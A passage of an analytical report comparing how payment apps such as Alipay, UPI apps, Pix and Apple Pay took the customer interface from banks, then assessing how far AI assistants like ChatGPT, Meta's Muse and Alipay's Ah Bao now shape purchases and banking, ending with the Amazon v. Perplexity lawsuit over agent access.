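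The value of wallet payments fell during 2026, from 84.8 trillion yuan in the first quarter to 78.5 trillion in the third. The value of banks' own mobile payments fell even faster, so the drop in wallet payments doesn't mean that banks were winning customers back. Wang Pengbo, a payments analyst, attributes it to a crackdown on fake transactions and a market with few new users left.

Estimates of Alipay's and WeChat Pay's market share vary widely because they measure different markets. Insurance Journal (2021) cites a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that estimated their combined share of mobile payments at 94%. For 2024, Yicai Global's *China Adds Alipay, Tenpay to PBOC’s Anti-Money Laundering Watchlist Amid Tightened Oversight* reports shares of 20.7% for Alipay and 18.3% for Tenpay in a broader market led by UnionPay, the national card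 network, with 26.6%. 中财网 reports that Alipay handled 41% of digital payments by value that year. The lower figures for 2024 probably do not reflect a collapse in the apps' share.

Once hundreds of millions of people were used to opening Alipay, regulators could still change who cleared the payments, who held the balances and who bore the risk on loans, but few customers had a reason to go back to their bank's app.

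### India: a shared rail and other companies' apps

India built its shared payment system before people were in the habit of using payment apps. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) opened in April 2016 and is run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned company. *Unstoppable* (Light, 2026) explains how a payment works. The user links her bank account to any UPI app she chooses. To pay, she scans the shop's code, enters the amount and a PIN, and presses send. UPI looks up both parties' banks and triggers an immediate transfer from one to the other. The app passes on the instruction but never holds the money.

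UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, up 21% from a year earlier, and accounted for 86.7% of India's non-cash payments in the first half of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026).

India's banks owned the company that ran UPI, had their own apps on it and held users' accounts, yet they lost the interface almost completely. In February 2026, 47 non-bank apps started 97.1% of UPI payments, and 44 bank apps started the other 2.9%. The most popular bank app started 0.7% of all UPI payments.

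Money probably explains part of this. Since January 2020 the government has barred banks and apps from charging shops for ordinary UPI payments, so banks lost money on each one. Google and PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, could still afford to spend heavily on cashback because someone who opens an app every day may later buy insurance or take out a loan through it.

Indian banks nevertheless lost less than Chinese banks did. A UPI payment runs directly between two bank accounts, so the customer's bank can still see whom she paid, even though PhonePe and Google Pay have information about her purchases too. Her money also stays in her account until she spends it.

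### The cap and the fee

NPCI became worried about relying on two companies. In November 2020 it announced that no outside app could start more than 30% of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. It has since moved the deadline for existing apps from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026. PhonePe still had 45.1% in October 2026 and Google Pay had 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). The article's sources expected a third, shorter delay. NPCI might also raise the limit, perhaps to 40%.

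The cap is less restrictive than it sounds, because an app above the limit has to stop signing up new users but its existing users can go on paying as before. If PhonePe's users made no more payments than they do now, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%. At the past year's growth rate that would take about two years, or longer if PhonePe's users also paid more often.

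Competition has already reduced concentration among payment apps. The two leaders' combined share of payments fell from 85.1% in October 2024 to 77% two years later. Outlook Business (2026) reports that the top three apps' combined share fell from 95.2% in January 2024 to 87% in May 2026. Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, argues that market share shouldn't be the concern, because 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and nothing stops a rival from signing them up. Nigam has an obvious interest in this argument, but the rules do make entry easy. A user who switches from PhonePe to a new app keeps the same bank account and can pay all the same shops. Even so, easy switching has reduced the two leaders' share only slowly.

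UPI's operator also decides what the apps may earn. In September 2026 NPCI announced a merchant discount rate (MDR), a fee that shops pay, of 0.4% on many purchases above 2,000 rupees, with a maximum of 300 rupees. The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026) gives the split. On a purchase of 5,000 rupees, the shop would pay 20 rupees:

| Who receives it | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
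| The customer's bank | 40% | 8 rupees |
| The payment gateway, which connects the shop | 30% | 6 rupees |
| The app | 20% | 4 rupees |
| The bank that sponsors the app on UPI | 10% | 2 rupees |

The customer's bank would earn twice as much as the app she uses. In the bargaining model from earlier in the report, an app with nearly half the market could demand most of a bank's margin by threatening to send its users to other banks. PhonePe can't make that threat over payments, because any bank on UPI is open to users of every UPI app and NPCI sets the fee for all of them.

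The fee hasn't started yet. Opposition politicians called it a tax, and NPCI postponed it from 15 October until after the Diwali holiday. Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the fee would probably wait until after state elections due before March. Control by a bank-owned company keeps the apps from dictating prices, but it also makes banks' income from the rail depend on politics.

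### Brazil: a shared rail inside the banks' own apps

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, its instant payment system, in November 2020. The central bank runs both the payment network and the directory that matches a phone number, email address or tax number to an account. It required every institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to offer Pix. Individuals generally pay nothing to use it, but banks may charge businesses. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the average charge at 0.22% in 2022, compared with more than 1% for debit cards and about 2.2% for credit cards. By 2024 Brazilians were making more than 60 billion Pix payments a year.

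Pix resembles UPI in most respects, but the two systems differed in who could offer an app. In India, a technology company could build an app that made payments from accounts at any bank. In Brazil, a company that wanted to offer Pix at first had to hold the customer's account itself. The central bank began letting apps start payments from accounts held elsewhere only in late 2021, when people were already used to paying with Pix in their banking apps.

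Timing may have mattered too. WhatsApp, Brazil's most popular messaging app with more than 100 million users there, launched payments in the country in June 2020. About a week later the central bank told Visa and Mastercard to suspend the service while it examined the effects on competition and privacy. It allowed WhatsApp transfers in March 2021, four months after Pix opened. Critics thought the central bank was clearing the way for its own system. Whatever the central bank's motive, WhatsApp missed the months when people were choosing how to pay by phone. It might not have won anyway. WhatsApp has long offered UPI payments in India but is only the tenth-largest UPI app there.

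Brazil's older banks still faced competition. Nubank, an online-only rival, had more than 100 million customers in the country by 2025. It holds its customers' accounts and makes loans at its own risk, so when it takes customers from an older bank, it replaces that bank rather than capturing its interface. Pix kept the interface with the institutions that hold the money, but any one of them could still lose customers to another.

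### Apple Pay: a fee for access to the phone

Apple has taken a much smaller part of the banks' business. Since 2014, iPhone owners have been able to pay in shops by adding an existing card to Apple Pay and holding the phone to the terminal. The payment runs over the ordinary card network, and the bank keeps the account, the loan and the record of where the customer shopped. Apple says it keeps no transaction information that it can tie to an individual. In return for access to its users, it reportedly charges American banks 0.15% of each credit card purchase and half a cent for each debit card purchase.

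Apple could charge this because it controlled the iPhone's near-field communication (NFC) chip, which sends the payment to the terminal. It didn't let other wallets use the chip for payments in shops, so banks couldn't offer the same service from their own apps.

A dispute in Australia tested whether banks could resist Apple Pay. In 2016 three of the four largest banks and a smaller one asked the competition authority for permission to negotiate with Apple as a group and to refuse Apple Pay together while they negotiated. They wanted their own apps to have access to the iPhone's contactless chip. The fourth large bank, ANZ, had already signed with Apple and was advertising Apple Pay. The authority rejected the request in March 2017. Each bank that held out alone then risked losing customers to ANZ, which offered Apple Pay. Commonwealth Bank and NAB began offering it in 2019, and Westpac followed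 in 2020.

The European Commission addressed the same problem through competition law, opening a case in 2020. In July 2024 it accepted legally binding ten-year commitments from Apple. Apple must give other wallets free access to the chip in the European Economic Area and let users choose one of them as their default. The Norwegian payment app Vipps launched its own contactless payments on the iPhone that December, and PayPal followed in Germany in 2025.

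Banks can now refuse Apple's terms and still offer payment by phone, which should limit what Apple can charge them. Cardholders have less reason to care, since the fee doesn't appear on their bills and their cards are already in Apple's wallet.

### Open banking: a right that most people had little use for

Britain and the European Union tried to open up banking by giving outside companies a legal right to access bank accounts. From January 2018 Britain's competition authority required the nine largest banks to build standard connections for outside companies, and an EU directive created similar rights across the Union. With a customer's consent, a licensed company can read her transactions or start a payment from her account, and the bank can't charge it for basic access. In principle, this gives outside apps much of what UPI gives PhonePe.

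The results were modest. By mid-2025 Britain had about 15 million active open banking connections, though the same person can be counted more than once. People mostly use them for particular jobs, such as sending a small firm's transactions to its accounting software, viewing several accounts on one screen or paying a tax bill. They still open their bank's app to check their balance or send money to a friend. Few move their accounts, either. A separate British service that transfers current accounts within seven working days handles just over a million switches a year. When the European Commission reviewed its rules in 2023, it said open banking had had mixed success and noted that the quality of banks' connections varied.

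British shoppers already had contactless cards and free instant bank transfers, so an outside payment app had little to improve on. Early rules also made customers prove their identity to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many connections lapsed. Banks earned nothing from providing basic access, so they had little reason to make it pleasant to use.

### What separates the cases

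| | Who owns the rail | Whose app people mostly use | Who sees the purchase | Who earns the fee | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China before NetsUnion | Alipay and Tencent, through accounts at many banks | Alipay and WeChat Pay | The app | Mainly the app | Banks, including the companies' own accounts |
| China now | The central bank and payment companies | Alipay and WeChat Pay | The app, with more oversight by the state | Mainly the app | Banks, with wallet balances at the central bank |
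| UPI | A company that banks own | PhonePe and Google Pay | The app and the customer's bank | Almost nobody until the new fee starts | Banks |
| Pix | The central bank | The account holder's own institution | That institution | Mainly the shop's institution | Banks and rivals such as Nubank |
| Apple Pay | Card networks | Apple's wallet | The customer's bank | The bank, which pays Apple a share | Banks |
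| Open banking | Existing bank payment systems | The bank's own app | The bank and any app the customer allows | The outside app, if it charges the shop | Banks |

Five systems are too few to isolate a single cause, and the countries differ in many other ways, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations. A shared rail isn't enough to keep customers in their banks' apps, since Indian banks had one and still lost the interface. British banks kept it even though other companies had a legal right of access, so that right isn't enough to draw customers away.

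Outside apps did best where they offered something people badly lacked and arrived before the banks' own apps became a habit. Alipay let people without cards shop online and let street vendors take electronic payments. In Britain, paying was already easy, so outside apps had less to offer. Brazil's central bank met the need itself with a payment system, which it put in the apps of institutions that held people's accounts before outside apps could use it.

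Once banks lost the interface, the rules of the payment system affected what else they lost. Chinese banks could no longer see what their customers bought, because payments ran through the wallet companies' own accounts. Indian banks lost the interface for an even larger share of their customers' payments, but they kept the records and stand to get the largest share of any fee. This weakens the first premise of the argument about assistants, that whoever controls the interface gets the information and income. That happened in China, where private companies designed the connections, but much less in India, where a bank-owned company designed them.

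AI assistants resemble the successful apps in some ways. Like Taobao and WeChat, the most popular assistants attracted a huge number of users for other reasons before they offered to handle money. They are free or cheap, and they don't need to hold deposits. They also offer help with comparing banks, insurers and energy suppliers, which most people lack even in rich countries. Open banking made such comparisons technically easier, but customers still had to find a suitable app, grant it access and act on its recommendations.

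In payments, assistants look more like Apple Pay than Alipay. ChatGPT Wallet runs over the existing card networks, and OpenAI has no private clearing system, pool of customer balances or payment codes on shop counters. Most assistant providers also don't control the device as Apple does, although Google makes both an assistant and Android. Assistants are entering markets where people can already pay easily, so a new way to pay is unlikely to win many users by itself.

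Assistants also influence which bank people choose, which payment apps mostly don't. Someone who switches from Google Pay to PhonePe keeps the same bank, but an assistant that compares savings accounts can lead her to a new one. NPCI can set what an app earns on a grocery payment, but its fee schedule doesn't cover what a bank might pay an assistant's provider to recommend the bank's accounts.

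## How much of the interface AI assistants hold now

In November 2026, 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. But AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday that month, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Either figure can mislead, because an assistant takes over much less of an institution's interface when it answers a question than when it chooses or buys for someone.

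### Four degrees of use

The saver from the first section could hand over more or less of her decision:

1. She asks for information, such as whether 0.5% is a poor rate, and still has to find a bank herself.
2. She asks for a shortlist. The assistant names three accounts, and she picks one and opens it.
3. She lets the assistant fill in the application or place the order, but confirms it before anything happens.
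4. She gives standing permission. The assistant keeps her money in the best insured account and moves it without asking again.

A bank can lose a customer at the second degree, when the assistant narrows the choice to three accounts. If the bank's account isn't among them, it makes no difference to the bank whether the customer or the assistant fills in the form. A news site can lose a reader at the first degree, when the assistant provides information, because information is what the site supplies.

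People use AI assistants more to find information than to complete transactions. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports on a March 2026 survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI tools to answer questions. Their two most common uses were asking general questions and researching products or services. Completing a purchase was the least common.

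### Answers that replace visits to publishers

The best measurements of how much of the interface AI assistants hold concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began putting above many of its search results in 2024. Publishers say the summaries take their readers, while Google says they send people to useful pages through their links.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in about 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits.

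Some of that gap could come from the questions themselves. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to visit a website, with or without a summary. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

For an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. For another, it left Google unchanged. On searches that triggered a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. A revision in June put the fall at 39.8%,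 according to PPC Land.

Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so publishers lost roughly ten clicks for every hundred searches. People didn't search more often to compensate, and clicks on advertisements didn't change. Participants were about as satisfied with their searches without the summaries. The experiment covered only fairly active users of Chrome on desktop, so the loss on phones could be larger or smaller.

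The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many of them left the study, and some installed other extensions to get around the redirect. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary search, but they were probably the ones who liked AI Mode most.

The loss looks smaller for a whole website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European countries where most readers of the German and French versions live. Over the rest of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to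 the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss came from American readers, their visits fell by about 12–14%. Google was also showing summaries on only some searches at the time. So the Wikipedia result and the experiment are compatible, although something else that affected only English-language searches could have contributed to the fall.

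Commercial publishers have reported losses too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, in which the median publisher's visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. The survey is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because these publishers want compensation or regulation and because interest in news varies from year to year.

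Google already stood between readers and publishers, but its AI Overviews let it keep readers it used to send to publishers' sites. People who go straight to a newspaper's site or app don't see these summaries, so publishers with loyal readers have some protection.

### Choosing what to buy

Surveys suggest that shoppers often use AI to decide what to buy. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers did so. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. The 54% includes both people who once asked for a summary of reviews and people who buy whatever the assistant names.

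Surveys of intentions are even less useful. In September, EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reported that 69% of American consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. Retailers can learn from this that people are curious, but not how many will follow a recommendation.

Adobe sells analytics and marketing software to retailers. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shopping sites through links in AI services rose by 91% from the previous Cyber Monday and by 1,373% over two years. These figures imply growth of about 670% in the first year, so growth has slowed a great deal. They don't show what share of all visits came from AI. Older intermediaries still brought in more than half of online revenue that day: 31.5% came from paid search and 25.1% from affiliates and partners, including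 influencers.

*AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. In September the difference was 90%. This comparison doesn't show that assistants create sales. Suppose 100 people are looking for a rucksack and five will buy one from a particular shop. If all 100 browse the shop's site, 5% of visitors buy. If they compare rucksacks in a chat first and only 50 click through, including the five buyers, 10% of visitors buy, but the shop still sells five rucksacks.

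The higher rate fits the idea that people now do more of their comparing before they reach the shop. If so, Adobe's count also misses the shoppers who matter most for interface capture, those who never clicked through to the shop because an assistant recommended a different one.

### OpenAI's first checkout

In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. It started with American sellers on Etsy, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would soon follow. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), a user asked for a product and got recommendations from across the web. If the merchant had joined, the user could confirm the delivery details and pay in the chat, and the merchant then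 shipped the goods and handled returns.

Few merchants joined Instant Checkout, OpenAI's shopping feature in ChatGPT. In early March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen merchants on the platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI confirmed that month that it was moving away from the feature. Walmart had also signed up, but Daniel Danker, an executive there, called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", Retail Insight Network reported.

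Shoppers could still find products in ChatGPT, but they now paid in the merchant's online store. OpenAI also worked with retailers on apps inside ChatGPT. These apps can take payments, but Forrester found that most merchants with apps appeared to send customers to their own sites to pay.

Instant Checkout was a poor test of whether people want to buy through an assistant, because so few merchants were available. Forrester's survey suggests that demand was also weak, but people with so few merchants to choose from would have reported few purchases even if they had wanted to buy more.

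OpenAI discontinued its checkout but kept its recommendations, which matter more for bargaining power. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI began testing a hub where companies can manage their profiles in ChatGPT, and separate agents that answer customers' questions on a company's behalf. ChatGPT Wallet followed two days later. In Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments work, describes the wallet as the next step for someone who has already found something to buy. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, but only American Pro subscribers can use the wallet.

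### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, mainly as an agent that acts for people rather than as a chatbot. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) lists sending emails, booking travel, filling out forms, lowering bills and making purchases among its tasks. Muse divides large tasks into steps, keeps working after users close the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. Most people can use it free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

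Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, with a browser the user can watch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes the main safeguard, a separate system called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A user can give Muse read-only access to a service, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period.

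Muse offers both the third and the fourth degree of use, because it asks for approval of sensitive actions but can carry out lower-risk ones that the user authorised earlier. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving without looking. Approval on its own is therefore weak evidence that a person is still making the decision.

Three kinds of figures describe how many people use Muse:

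- About three weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* took these numbers from Meta's internal data.
- The app tracker Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million American downloads in the first 40 days. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) adds that 30% of American users were still using the app after seven days, and that Muse took up an estimated 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first weeks of October.
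- By early December, Muse was available in eight countries and had about 510,000 downloads a day, with seven-day retention of 45%. That is close to Facebook's 43%, according to 金融界's *过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026).

The last article's title refers to more than 700 million users, but that figure is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people in the eight countries have internet access. Meta's weekly figures are the most informative of these, though they are two months old and don't show what people asked Muse to do.

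### Orders that agents place

Forter screens online orders for fraud. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completed, from finding the product to paying for it, separately from visits through an AI link and sales that AI influenced in any way. From Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. In the last full week of November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

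Forter doesn't give the number of orders behind the 197-fold increase. If Manic's figure of one order in 6,150 held for Forter's merchants, agents would have placed only about one order in a million the year before. Shopify similarly claims that agents sold 3.3 times as much on its platform as on the previous Black Friday. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, points out that nobody has given a dollar figure for those sales. Forter and Shopify both sell services to online merchants and gain if merchants think they need to prepare for agents.

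Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, Stripe processed $20 million in orders from AI agents, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about one dollar in 2,000. It roughly agrees with Manic's count, because Forter's average agent order was $218, more than twice the $98 for direct purchases, which would make Stripe's $20 million about 92,000 orders.

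Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, described agent shopping as a three-month-old technology and said people who tried it seemed to be coming back. Stripe has an interest in its success, but he was right that the technology was new.

Muse also avoids the problem that held back Instant Checkout, because it uses a shop's ordinary web pages and the shop doesn't have to join anything. Agents that work this way placed 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network in early September and 80% by late November. The rest went through connections that shops had set up. Agents can now buy from far more shops, although some, including Amazon, have tried to block them.

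None of these figures measures standing permission. Forter and Stripe don't separate orders that the shopper approved a second before the agent completed them from orders approved a month before. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, so none of its orders can belong to the fourth degree yet.

### Asking about money and moving it

There is much less evidence about banking. Oliver Wyman's *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* cites an Adobe figure that visits to American banking sites from AI services rose by 1,200% in six months, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many visits there were.

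There appears to be no reliable public count of how many people ask assistants about money or how many let an assistant move it. The PYMNTS survey of "AI power users" covered only enthusiasts, and banks' warnings about agents in customers' accounts don't show how common those agents are. Claude's finance feature is read-only, so its users can't go beyond the second degree.

Assistants are most likely to affect banks soon through shortlists. Credit Karma, a marketplace that matches people with credit cards and loans, has an app inside ChatGPT. A bank can gain a customer this way without building anything for ChatGPT, but both ChatGPT and Credit Karma are then between the bank and the customer, and Credit Karma influences which offers the customer sees.

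Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks, expects assistants to become a dominant source of new card customers by 2030. It starts by assuming that online card marketplaces will keep growing by 10% a year and that assistants will capture all of that growth. After four years, assistants would have about a third of the marketplaces' business, but this figure comes from the assumptions rather than from observed customer behavior.

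It also estimates that agents will account for at least 12% of online shopping in 2029. If this means orders that agents place, their share would have to grow about 240-fold from Stripe's one dollar in 2,000. Forter's figures show that such growth can happen in a year from almost nothing, but they give little reason to expect it again from a larger base.

### China's wallets add assistants

Chinese companies are further along in letting people buy things through an assistant, partly because some own the assistant, the shop and the payment service. Alibaba has connected its assistant, Qwen, to its shopping site Taobao and to Alipay. In January 2026 an Alibaba executive ordered 40 cups of milk tea with one spoken command, and a courier delivered them half an hour later.

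A summary published with Caixin's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reports that Alipay's AI Pay feature passed 100 million users and handled 200 million transactions during the 2026 Chinese New Year holiday. An AI system wrote the summary, so the numbers deserve some caution. Users still had to confirm each payment, which puts AI Pay at the third degree.

AI Pay's 200 million holiday transactions are roughly two thousand times the number of agent orders that Stripe's $20 million suggests. But the total is small for China, where non-bank payment companies handled an average of about 3.5 billion payments a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they handle 200 million in less than an hour and a half. AI Pay's total also averages about two transactions per user, which could mean that many people were just trying it.

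In mid-2026 Alipay rebuilt its app around an assistant called Ah Bao and released it as a public test version. Cheng's *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era* describes how a chat box replaces the usual grid of services. A user can ask for nearby milk tea coupons, and Ah Bao finds the offers, places the order and pays. It handles 72 common tasks, such as checking account activity, paying bills, using government services and arranging transport. Other companies can connect their services to it through the Model Context Protocol and similar standards.

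Alipay used to be used only at the end of a purchase, after the customer had chosen a tea, for example, in a delivery app. Through its AI assistant, Ah Bao, Alipay can now influence which shop the customer buys from. A company representative said that many people in the early trial opened Ah Bao just to play with it and ask odd questions. Counting everyone who talks to Ah Bao would therefore overestimate how many people let it choose or buy things for them.

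WeChat Pay has chosen a narrower role with its AI card, a payment function that other companies can put inside their own assistants. The card first appeared in an agent called WorkBuddy. The assistant can spend only the money the user has moved onto the card from her WeChat balance. The assistant picks a product and places the order, but the user has to confirm the purchase and enter a password before any money leaves the card.

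This design lets whoever runs the assistant decide what to recommend. WeChat Pay took over the customer interface from Chinese banks, but here customers reach it through someone else's interface. Its parent company, Tencent, still owns WeChat itself, where the operators of many of those assistants are likely to look for users.

### The pace compared with the wallets

Assistants have gained users faster than the wallets did, but people use them mostly for conversation. Alipay was eight and a half years old when it launched Yu'e Bao, which then gained 40 million users in six months. AI Pay reached 100 million users about five months after its September 2025 debut. Both benefited from starting inside an app that people already used to pay.

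Meta had to persuade people to install Muse as a new app. People downloaded it about 23 million times in its first 30 days and the 30 days to early December combined, which is fast even with Meta's heavy promotion. But people who download Muse may never buy anything, unlike those who joined Yu'e Bao, who had moved money into it.

The number of transactions is also a better measure for wallets than for assistants. People get into the habit of using a wallet through hundreds of small payments, whereas an assistant might help someone choose a savings account once in three years, and that one answer could move $12,000 and every later deposit. A bank could therefore lose much of its business because of assistants' recommendations, even if agents' share of payments remained tiny.

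### What would show that the interface had moved

The most useful measure is the share of an institution's new customers who choose it from an assistant's shortlist and wouldn't have come otherwise. The institution would lose these customers if it refused to deal with the assistant, so they determine its bargaining position.

Suppose a bank opens 1,000 savings accounts a month, and 300 of those customers found it through an assistant. If 60 of them would have found the bank anyway, it would lose 240 accounts a month by refusing to deal with the assistant. Few banks could accept losing nearly a quarter of their new business. If only ten customers came through the assistant, the bank would lose at most ten accounts and could ignore the provider's terms.

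No natural cut-off separates these cases. India's payment operator chose 30% as the largest share one app should have. If a similar share of new customers came through a single assistant, that would be strong evidence that the interface had moved to the assistant. Standing permission could matter at a lower share, because people who have handed over the choice no longer look at banks' offers themselves. If 5% of a bank's customers gave assistants permission to move their savings, and those customers held a third of its idle deposits, the bank would have to respond to the assistants' rules.

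Providers could measure directly how much of the interface their assistants hold by leaving a bank or shop off the shortlist for a random group of users and counting how many still go to it. Agarwal and Sen did something similar when they hid Google's summaries, which is why the evidence is strongest for publishers. Publishers lost more than a third of their clicks on searches that triggered a summary, enough to show that part of the interface has moved to the summaries.

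For shops, the uncertainty is mostly about how much AI assistants shape shoppers' shortlists. More than half of shoppers use AI to help them choose, but many of them also look at Google, Amazon and the shop's own site, and the surveys don't show which of these determined their choice. Agents complete far too small a share of orders to give a provider much power over an established retailer. There is hardly any evidence yet that banks' interface with customers has moved to assistants. The first sign would probably be a change in where new customers come from, well before many people let an assistant move their money.

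## Whether institutions can keep assistants out

An institution that fears losing its customers to an AI assistant can block it, allow it under certain conditions, or offer an assistant of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents and is building its own.

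An institution can refuse only assistants that try to read its pages, log in, buy or move money. It can't stop an assistant from advising a saver, who can act on the advice herself.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet.

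Amazon then tried to block the browser. In its complaint, summarised in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon says it blocked Comet's digital fingerprint (technical details that distinguish one browser from another) and Perplexity released an update to evade the block. Browsers also identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

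In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that agents make shopping worse for customers and should operate openly. Perplexity called this bullying and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

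On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The main dispute was whether a customer's permission was enough to let Perplexity's assistant into her Amazon account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Chesney sided with Amazon, which had told Perplexity in writing that it did not consent. Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected.

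The ban never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, paused it on appeal and lifted it on 4 August.

### Who "accesses" a website

The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, so the appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. WSGR, a law firm, sets out the court's description of how Comet works:

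1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on her own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, for instance to click on a particular product.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then contacts Amazon again.

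The judges first asked whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that only the user's browser did. They then considered whether Perplexity was using the assistant as a tool to access the servers, and decided that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be responsible, because "whoever" in the law means a person.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule also affects lawsuits under the CFAA, because the same wording applies to lawsuits and prosecutions. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its users might have been guilty of helping it do so. The judges doubted that Congress had wanted to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

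Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court had assumed the company accessed Facebook's servers and had concentrated on whether it had permission. In a later case, a browser extension had collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The judges thought Comet was closer to that extension, though they acknowledged that Comet's assistant did more.

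Where the browser runs therefore matters a great deal. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks, so Amazon argued that they were not passive. If the same clicks came from a browser in a data centre, Amazon would notice little difference, but the legal result might change.

### What the court didn't decide

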